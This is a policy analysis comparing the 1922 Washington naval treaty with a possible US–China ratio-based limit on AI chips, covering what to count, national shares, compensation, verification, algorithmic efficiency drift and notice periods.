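Chips are easier to count than the table might suggest, because training a leading model takes thousands of them and few firms can make the best ones. The MIRI draft would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility, a cluster that cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs around 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. Running at half that rate, sixteen of them would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the training-run size that the draft bans. To reach it in a useful time, a violator would have to link many hidden clusters, and the links,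 power use and purchases would all leave evidence. The draft would use sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, electricity monitoring, challenge inspections and whistleblowers to find existing chips. Naval attachés did a similar job in the 1920s with fewer tools, but they were looking for ships 200 metres long.

The most serious difference from the naval case is how much AI could improve under a cap. By the draft's estimate, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the draft's limit. The research group Epoch AI estimated that, over roughly the decade to 2023, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. If that continued, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 within the limit after about fifteen months. Finke assumes a similar cap and accepts that it would not pause AI development. A hardware cap would also create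 the fixed stock of chips assumed in the research model above, so it does not rule out the top row of that table.

For this reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, including some machine-learning research, and check compliance partly by interviewing researchers. The Washington treaty had no similar provisions for naval design, and Japan designed the *Yamato* while still bound by the treaty's limits.

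The wish to save money pushed the naval powers towards a limit in 1921, but a limit on AI would cost money, because the machines it restricts also earn revenue from civilian use. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets and give up the American lead. Public opinion creates a little of the pressure for a limit that tax revolts created in 1921. In the American elections of November 2026, voters in both parties opposed unchecked building of data centres, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). However, they complained about noise and pollution, which a government could address by moving the buildings.

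Private ownership matters less than it first appears. Private yards built many of the battleships, and the treaty barred them from building ships over its limits for foreign customers. States can bind companies by law. In November, Trump announced penalties for American firms that build data centres abroad, which would also make their capacity easier to count. The harder problem is that a government has to persuade or compel a company to give up its product, whereas it can bargain away its own battleships.

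Ratios are simpler to set between two leaders than among three. Britain had to worry about Japan and Germany together, and could not settle a share for one without the other. But a pact between the two AI leaders would soon have to deal with outsiders, who are closer behind than France and Italy ever were behind the naval leaders. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

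Of the features that made the treaty work, distance is the one with no good substitute in AI. The Pacific was wide enough that an unequal ratio could still leave both countries safe. Software loses no strength crossing an ocean, and a stolen model works as well in its new country as in its old one. If anything can replace distance, it is the nuclear force each side would have left after an attack, which limits what a stronger rival can do with its advantage. The weaker party could tolerate an unequal share of AI only while its own nuclear force was safe.

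### What writers take from the Washington treaty

The R Street Institute pairs the treaty with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed and secretly broke on a huge scale. It argues that both agreements failed because compliance was hard to verify and it was easy to defect, and that AI has both problems because "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage". That explanation is wrong for the naval treaty, since battleships were easy to verify, the cheating was small, and Japan left openly after giving two years' notice.

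Tonnage did not track a warship's ability well, but the admirals accepted it because foreigners could measure it. Computation could serve as a similarly rough measure for AI, even if, as R Street argues, nobody can count a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) in a way that tracks its ability. R Street's claim about tonnage is therefore only partly right. However, an AI research programme can look the same whether or not it breaks the rules. Naval limits had no equivalent problem, so the Biological Weapons Convention is a better warning of this difficulty.

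Scher and colleagues use the treaty's list of named ships as a precedent for their draft. Naming worked in 1922 because there were seventy ships and each could be in only one place. It would fail for chips, which are small and numerous, but could work for the largest data centres, which are few and visible from space. A limit could start with a list of these buildings, but it would still require counting chips because the list would not show what machines are inside.

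Finke uses the treaty to ask how a limit on AI should end. He surveys arms and environmental agreements, including Washington, and reports that none specified criteria under which the whole treaty would lapse. Washington is an exception, because Article XXIII ended the treaty for all five powers once any one of them gave notice and the termination date arrived. This doesn't undermine his argument, though, because no clause tied the end of the limits to naval competition becoming less dangerous.

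He recommends limits for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when it would be safe to relax them, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. The naval precedent supports a fixed period, since the treaty's own term kept Japan in for years after its navy wanted to leave. It also supports his warning that developers who expect a limit to expire will prepare for its end, as Britain did when it ordered gun turrets in 1936. The naval powers planned a review for 1931, but any amendment needed the agreement of all five, and an organisation that needed unanimity could be deadlocked in the same way.

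Dodge, a scholar at an American defence think tank, and Hochberg, a physicist and chip entrepreneur, oppose AI arms control altogether, citing Versailles and the Soviet treaties as precedents. They call counting and capping AI a "category error". They argue that the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with no visible change in any inventory, and that computing time, model weights and engineers cannot be inspected or capped. They expect American companies to obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, and China's ruling party to let its own firms ignore it. They also think China wants limits because it is behind and could catch up while others slow down. An author's note discloses that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part containing the argument about counting, based on a conversation with one of them, though that is no reason to think the argument wrong.

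Their preferred alternative, strict export controls on chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access, weakens their case. They admit that the present controls leak, citing eleven Chinese entities that sought restricted chips through cloud services. Effective controls would require the United States to know where advanced chips are and who is using them, which is most of what a cap would require. They are right that controls do not need China's consent, but by their own figures the Western hold on the supply chain has a half-life of five to ten years. After that, neither controls nor a cap could rely on counting chips at a few Western-controlled sources.

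Their point about China's motives is a strong objection to an equal cap, which would let the follower catch up, but a much weaker one to a limit that preserves each side's position. Hughes offered a limit of that kind while the United States was ahead, and Japan accepted it because a race would have left it further behind. The case for an agreement on AI also compares a limit with a race, and adds that the race endangers both sides. Scher and colleagues argue that the companies and governments racing towards superintelligence are in a trap that none can leave alone. They also argue that a halt would reduce the risks of war and misuse, which gives even people who do not fear losing control of AI a reason to support it. Whether this persuades the leading country depends on how much it values winning. Dodge and Hochberg think that going as fast as possible is the only plausible policy, and a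 government that agrees with them will see nothing to gain from a ratio.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Official talks on AI between the United States and China resumed in 2026 as part of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the first dialogue took place in September, during the eighth round of those negotiations. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led it. R Street objects that a finance ministry lacks the technical knowledge to lead such talks, and it had made the same objection to the diplomats Beijing sent to talks under President Biden. At the Washington conference, Hughes relied on naval experts for his figures but made the decisions himself.

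Later that month Trump received the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at the White House. They agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, and the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, as Ben Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In a speech on 10 November, covered by *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the dialogue's aims were to prevent misunderstandings, compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command.

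Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human involved. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to the Chinese state news agency, Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the military understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The next day Trump, who had been reluctant to add guardrails in September, announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details.

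*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), says that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date for the officials' exchange, which was due by that month. Whether the session took place remains unconfirmed.

None of these understandings limits a quantity. The closest parallel at Washington is the promise in the Four-Power Treaty to consult if a dispute arose, which came before the ratio was settled and helped Japan accept it. Hughes opened the conference by offering to scrap 845,740 tons of American ships, whereas in 2026 the American government is trying to widen its lead in AI. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead and China was probably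 many years behind in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Linking AI to trade gives each government something to exchange, much as Hughes could exchange bases for tonnage, but it also exposes the talks to tariff disputes. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* reports that Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December, and that the trade truce between their countries was due to expire on 10 January 2027. In the last week of November, the United States announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China.

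## Drafting a ratio-based limit on AI

To agree on a ratio, Washington and Beijing would first have to ask their experts for a yardstick, as Hughes did in the summer of 1921.

### What to count

The United States and China could measure each country's installed chips, the computation it uses to train a model, the electric power of its data centres, or the money it spends on them. The choice of measure changes the ratio before any bargaining begins. Huawei runs a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, and Anthropic uses one that Amazon built at New Carlisle, Indiana. The figures below come from two Epoch AI sources, *Huawei Horinger* and a summary of its research.

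| | Horinger | New Carlisle | Horinger as a share of New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, in H100-equivalents | 81,000 | about 700,000 | 12% |
| Power | 170 MW | about 1,100 MW | 15% |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35 billion | 18% |

Huawei's chips use more electricity and cost more for the same rated speed, so the Chinese site looks larger in megawatts or dollars than in chips. National totals show the same effect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on Epoch's data on chip owners, gives about 11 per cent in gigawatts. China would do best if the negotiators set the shares in gigawatts and enforced them in chips, much as Britain gained from rating its old ships in "legend" tons.

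A cap on power would also let each side increase its computation by putting better chips in the same building. A cap on spending would miss companies that rent computers abroad, and equal spending would not mean equal computation, because a dollar buys more of it in Indiana than in Inner Mongolia.

Training computation, measured in FLOP, is more closely related to what a model can do. But it describes one training run rather than a country's capacity, and a large developer can reach any modest limit very quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If all of them could work on one model at half speed, they would reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about ten minutes.

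Installed chips are the closest counterpart to tonnage. To convert a chip into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by an H100's, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. This leaves out memory and the links between chips, which also affect real performance. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, considered counting both but judged them too complex and variable to trigger a limit. Leaving them out matters, though, because the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

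Chip designers have already worked around a limit of this kind. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American export controls, much as navies designed the treaty cruiser to fit the Washington limits, and Chinese customers bought it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) values those imports at almost $18 billion for about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or some $82,000 each. That is 2.6 times the price of an H100 itself, which was about $31,000 by MIRI's figure for a sixteen-chip cluster. Scarcity probably explains some of the difference, but customers were probably also paying for something that H100-equivalents don't measure, such as the H20's large memory relative to its speed.

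A ratio should be based on each party's stock of AI chips, because few firms make the best ones and building or moving them takes time. An AI treaty would also need to cap the FLOP used in each training run, as the Washington treaty capped both a navy's total tonnage and the size of each ship. The AI treaty should count a chip from the day it leaves the factory. Otherwise, parties could stockpile uninstalled chips while the limit was in force, as the 1922 text let navies stockpile guns and engines.

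The burden of this choice would fall mostly on ordinary business. OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly in 2025 between research and serving customers, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI computing power probably goes to uses other than frontier AI. Google and Meta use a lot of it to recommend videos and advertisements.

### Shares under three rules

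Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were about a quarter of the world's stock at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, which implies a total near 20 million. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has since grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the stock grew at the same pace, it would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including China's own chips. If the 2026 stock were divided in the same proportions, the United States would have about 36 million and China about 5 million.

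These numbers are rough. Most of Epoch AI's ranges for chip sales run from two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it, and its May 2025 estimate, which covered only large clusters, put China's share at 15 per cent. The table applies three rules to the figures of 36 million and 5 million, and shows two versions of the equal-ceilings rule. The 5:1.5 ratio is invented, and would roughly double China's present share.

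| Rule | United States (millions) | China (millions) | China as a share of the United States | Change required or allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at current holdings | 36 | 5 | 14% | None |
| Negotiated ratio of 5:1.5 | 36 | 10.8 | 30% | China may add 5.8 million |
| Equal ceilings at the American level | 36 | 36 | 100% | China may add 31 million |
| Equal ceilings at the Chinese level | 5 | 5 | 100% | The United States retires 31 million |

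A freeze with China at 14 per cent of the American total appears to favour the United States, but China's view of it would depend on how it expected to fare in a race, as Katō Tomosaburō's view of the 60 per cent ratio did. Suppose the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2028 and the United States kept taking 72 per cent of new chips. If China got 5 per cent of new chips, it would end up with 8 per cent of the American total and would have done better to accept the freeze. If it got 15 per cent, it would end up with about 20 per cent of the American total and would regret having signed.

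There is evidence for both expectations. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of usable memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. But Europe 2031 assumes that China's share of the world's capacity will rise to around 15 per cent by 2031.

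The negotiated ratio would give China an allowance it could not soon fill with its own chips. The world added about 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026 on the estimate above. If Nvidia had made all of them, Huawei's output, at 4 per cent of Nvidia's, would be 1.2 million, and China would need nearly five years to add 5.8 million at that rate. China has other chipmakers and Huawei's output may grow, but for some time the value of a higher share would depend on whether the United States sold China the chips.

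If both countries had equal ceilings at the American level, the United States would lose nothing at first, because China would need more than 25 years to fill its allowance at Huawei's 2026 rate. But the United States would give up the right to stay ahead, and only its export controls would keep China from catching up. Equal ceilings at the Chinese level would require the United States to retire 86 per cent of its chips. By comparison, Hughes astonished the conference by offering to scrap 63 per cent of his country's capital ships, counting the unfinished ones at full weight.

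The ratio of chips probably exaggerates the American lead. Computation for training the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, so a sevenfold gap equals about fifteen months of growth, but the lead that Finke cites is only about seven months. Chinese developers may concentrate their chips on leading models and learn from Western ones. A limit that kept China at 14 per cent of chips would therefore keep its models much closer to the American ones than that share implies. This gives Beijing a reason to accept a low share and Washington a reason to doubt how much of its lead the limit would preserve.

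### Absolute ceilings in the published proposals

Proposals to fix national shares of AI computing power are hard to find, and there may be none. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four set numerical thresholds, all of them absolute, and the other four deal mainly with verification. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and the proposals listed under Miotti and Aguirre would ban them above 10^27. The largest run Epoch had recorded, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The Miotti and Aguirre proposals also cap the speed of a single cluster, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 5,000 and 50,000 H100s. New Carlisle is at least fourteen times larger than either.

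The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues sets the lowest ceiling. It bans training above 10^24 FLOP, about one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It also bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents must be in monitored facilities, but this rule does not limit how many chips a country can own. The United States could therefore keep its 36 million chips and China its 5 million, for running existing models. Both countries would face the same training limits, but the United States would keep its advantage in what it could sell.

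A ratio addresses the fear that a rival will pull ahead. MIRI worries about a system nobody can control, and that danger depends on how capable the system is, not on who builds it or what the rival has. If both countries doubled their chips, the ratio would stay the same but this danger would grow. A draft that addressed both fears would need a ratio for national capacity and an absolute ceiling for each training run.

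Writers who do want to preserve a lead generally propose doing so without an agreement. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that restricting exports of powerful chips is the best way to maximise the American advantage in the short term, and that in the long term the United States should stop China from expanding its own chipmaking. A proposal by the researcher Haydn Belfield, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises, more distantly resembles a ratio. It includes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five states as nuclear powers and bars its other parties from having nuclear weapons.

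### Compensation for the weaker power

Washington gave up little by agreeing to the freeze on Pacific bases, which mattered a great deal to Japan and added nothing to anyone's fleet. The most obvious concessions on AI, however, would add to someone's AI capabilities.

China might ask for chips first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which opposes selling them, estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100 and more memory, so such a sale would raise China from 5 million to 8 million H100-equivalents, or 22 per cent of the American total. The United States could deliver the chips in yearly batches and stop if it found a violation, though it could not recover those already delivered.

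It is unclear how much Beijing would concede for access to Western chips. Bessent said in November 2026, according to The Straits Times, that China had ordered few H200s, the best chip it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own supply. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* forecast that Chinese developers would keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips was unreliable. The government, which would sign any agreement, may want Western chips less than the developers do.

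The United States would give up less by sharing models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips and China threatens war over an American project. The two governments agree to slow the project down, with most of the checking done in the United States, and China might receive the previous generation of models or a share of American economic growth. The United States would lose little by sharing a model that China would match within seven months anyway. But it could not take back a copied model, and China could retrain the copy for cyberattacks. If the United States gave China access over the internet instead, China would know that the United States could end that access at any time.

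A limit on where each side puts its computing capacity would be the closest equivalent to the treaty's freeze on bases. Both governments could promise to keep every large data centre on a published list of sites on their own territory, with none on military bases or underground. This would reassure China that the United States was not hiding a project or hardening it against sabotage, without giving anyone more chips. Trump has already announced penalties for American firms that build data centres abroad, so the United States might give up as little as it did by promising not to fortify Guam. China could give up more, because its companies rent capacity abroad and would lose it unless the agreement made an exception. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves this rented capacity out of its count of Chinese chips.

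The siting limit also doesn't address what China probably fears most, that a much stronger AI could help the United States find and destroy its nuclear forces. A ban on using AI for that purpose would be almost impossible to verify. The United States could more plausibly limit the equipment AI would need for it, such as missile interceptors and networks of submarine sensors, which other governments can count to some extent. That would tie the AI ratio to a nuclear agreement, which would be much harder to negotiate, but it would address China's fear as Article XIX addressed Japan's.

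### Checking, and the size of violation that would escape

American export controls are the closest thing to a trial of chip tracking. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. To estimate the rest, Epoch assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of diverted chips, with a range from 10 to 80 per cent. It bases this rate partly on research into tax evasion and fraud.

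Simple bookkeeping revealed some of the detected cases. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Neither discrepancy proves smuggling, but a treaty inspectorate could investigate both at once. It would also have Beijing's help, which the export controls lack because selling these chips is legal inside China and Beijing has no reason to stop it.

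This much cheating would be tolerable under a ratio, since an extra 660,000 H100-equivalents on top of China's 5 million would raise its total from 14 to about 16 per cent of America's. But it would be disastrous for a ceiling on training runs. If a government could gather the smuggled chips in one place and run them at half speed, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about nine days.

Power monitoring has the same strengths and weaknesses. Epoch estimated Horinger's capacity without anyone's permission, using satellite images, a model of its cooling equipment and company disclosures. A secret site with tens of thousands of chips would need tens of megawatts and would be hard to hide. But 130 H100s running at half speed can perform 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. Even at Horinger's poor efficiency, they would need less than a third of a megawatt and would fit in an ordinary office building.

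| Method | Readiness in late 2026 | What it would probably catch | What would escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking from the factory | Partial; sales records exist but no international register | Diversions of tens of thousands of chips, often late | Small batches through many resellers |
| Satellites and power use | Working; outside researchers already do it | Undeclared sites of tens of megawatts | Clusters of hundreds or a few thousand chips |
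| Inspectors inside companies | Possible now, if both governments allow it | Unapproved training at declared sites | Anything at an undeclared site |
| Meters built into chips | Not ready for use in a treaty | Unapproved training on any metered chip | Older chips without meters |

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, governments cannot yet rely on chips that measure their own use or on cryptographic proofs that a training run obeyed the rules. The MIRI draft would therefore start with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips.

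AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) goes further and argues that there is no need to wait for better technology. Under its plan for "whole-lab inspection", Chinese and American inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to code, messages, work logs and records of computer use. They would compare those records with chipmakers' sales, and use satellite images and electricity data to look for anything undeclared.

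Coe and Vaynman would object that inspectors who can see everything learn more than whether a rival is complying. The plan's answer is that the companies' secrets are easy to steal anyway. That may be true, but whole-lab inspection is still awkward for a ratio. A chip limit at 5:1.5 preserves the American lead only as long as American algorithms are at least as good as the other side's, and inspectors reading the code of both countries' laboratories would tend to equalise the algorithms. Such inspection suits an agreement to slow down together much better than one meant to preserve the countries' ranking.

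### Efficiency drift

Better algorithms would steadily loosen any cap on chips. If the computation needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, the same cap allows 9 times as much effective computation after two years and 243 times as much after five. Epoch's central estimate for language models is close to that rate, with the required computation halving every eight months, but the estimate's interval runs from five to fourteen months.

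| Time for the required computation to halve | Gain in one year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 | 3.3 | 20 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 8 | 181 |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 28 | 4,096 |

These figures describe the past, when developers also had more chips to experiment on every year. A cap would end that growth. If half of each year's improvement (on a logarithmic scale) depended on having more chips, a threefold annual gain would fall to √3, or about 1.7, and five years would bring about a 16-fold increase instead of 243-fold. But a cap would also make efficiency the main way to compete, so developers would put more of their staff and money into it, as designers of treaty cruisers worked on speed and torpedoes. AI systems that do research could push the rate up further. Nobody has observed an AI industry under a binding cap, so even the direction of the change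 is uncertain.

Drift does much more damage to an absolute ceiling than to a ratio, which changes only if one side improves faster than the other. If both countries' algorithms improve threefold a year, China's 30 per cent remains 30 per cent. If American efficiency tripled each year while Chinese efficiency doubled, China's effective share would fall from 30 to 13 per cent in two years, and inspectors counting chips would not detect the change.

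If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, negotiators would have to cut MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP to about 4 × 10^21 after five years to keep the effective size of the largest training run constant. That is below the level at which the draft now requires monitoring. The same rule would cut the American allowance of installed chips from 36 million to about 150,000. No government would agree to that schedule, so a cap on chips would also need something like MIRI's restrictions on research.

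Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the ceiling, and lower it whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less computation than before. They cite the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission change its FLOP threshold without a full vote in parliament. The Commission can do this because it regulates companies under EU law, but a panel serving two rival governments would need both to accept its figure. Its tests would also have to be hard for developers to manipulate. A better default might be for the ceiling to fall on a fixed schedule unless both governments agreed to stop it, so that a deadlock would tighten the limit.

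### Notice, escalation and review

The Washington treaty required two years' notice to terminate it, about two-thirds of the time it took to build a battleship. Finke proposes four months' notice for an AI agreement, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. That notice period would be at the 28th percentile for length among 86 international agreements he cites.

Finke favours a short notice period because a country outside the agreement could acquire enough chips to match the signatories and start to build. The signatories would need to leave in time to stay ahead, so the notice period must be no longer than the outsider's construction time. The naval powers wanted long notice so that the remaining parties could respond to the one that was leaving. For AI, a two-year notice period would be dangerous in Finke's scenario. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the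 largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that pace it would grow about elevenfold in two years.

A draft could require a party leaving for its own reasons to give perhaps a year's notice, which is the planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site. A party responding to an outsider's buildup would instead use an escalator clause with a much shorter delay, and the other party could raise its ceiling in proportion, as the 1930 London treaty allowed. If an outsider built 2 million H100-equivalents and the United States added the same number, China could add 600,000 under the 5:1.5 ratio. The three months of consultation in the 1936 treaty would take up most of Finke's four months, so a few weeks would be more realistic.

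Notice gives much less protection if the agreement limits how parties use their chips instead of how many they own. A company can move chips from serving customers to training within days, and a large fleet would break MIRI's ceiling after a few minutes of computing. Finke mentions proposals under which each signatory would hold digital keys to the others' AI infrastructure and could stop it by withholding them. This would work better than notice, but he does not assume that such a system will exist. Without one, a limit on use may give the other party no time to respond, whereas a ceiling on installed chips gives it months.

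Finke also distinguishes ending a limit from relaxing it in steps. A council of experts might approve each increase once it judged that the risks had fallen. He notes that governments could disagree with the council about which risks matter, and would see its power as a loss of sovereignty. The council would also face pressure from companies that wanted the limit lifted and from rivals that benefited from keeping it. As with cruisers in the 1920s, events would be better triggers for a review than a fixed date. Two useful triggers would be a model that matches an earlier one using a third of the computation, and a new cluster above a set size anywhere in the world.

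### Where the draft is most likely to fail

The shares are the weakest part of a ratio-based limit on AI. In 1921, Britain and Japan expected to lose a naval race, and the United States could stop them from building only by agreement. Today the United States can hold back China's chip supply without China's consent, at least for some years, and the Institute for Progress wants it to do so. A government that expects to preserve or widen its lead by itself would sign a ratio only if it feared what it was building or what China might do in response. China would be fixing its share when its chip supply was unusually short, so its leaders should wait if they expect their own factories to close the gap.

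Computing capacity in other countries is another likely point of failure. If the United States has 72 per cent of the world's capacity and China 10, the remaining 18 per cent is about 9 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice China's total. American companies own some of it, and Chinese companies rent some of it. Counting chips by location would let both sides avoid the limit by putting capacity abroad, and counting by owner would leave out the capacity each side rents from others. Counting by user would require inspectors to read the customer records of every large cloud company. The delegates in 1922 never had to write a rule for this, because Japan could not have rented American battleships.

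Even if the parties settled their shares and closed that gap, the per-run ceiling could fail within a year or two of signature. A panel that met annually would be setting the ceiling for algorithms it had not yet seen, and a few hundred hidden chips, too few for satellites to detect, would be enough to exceed it. The ratio could hold despite both problems, since several hundred thousand undeclared chips would barely change it. The two governments might then preserve their relative positions while both kept building more capable systems.
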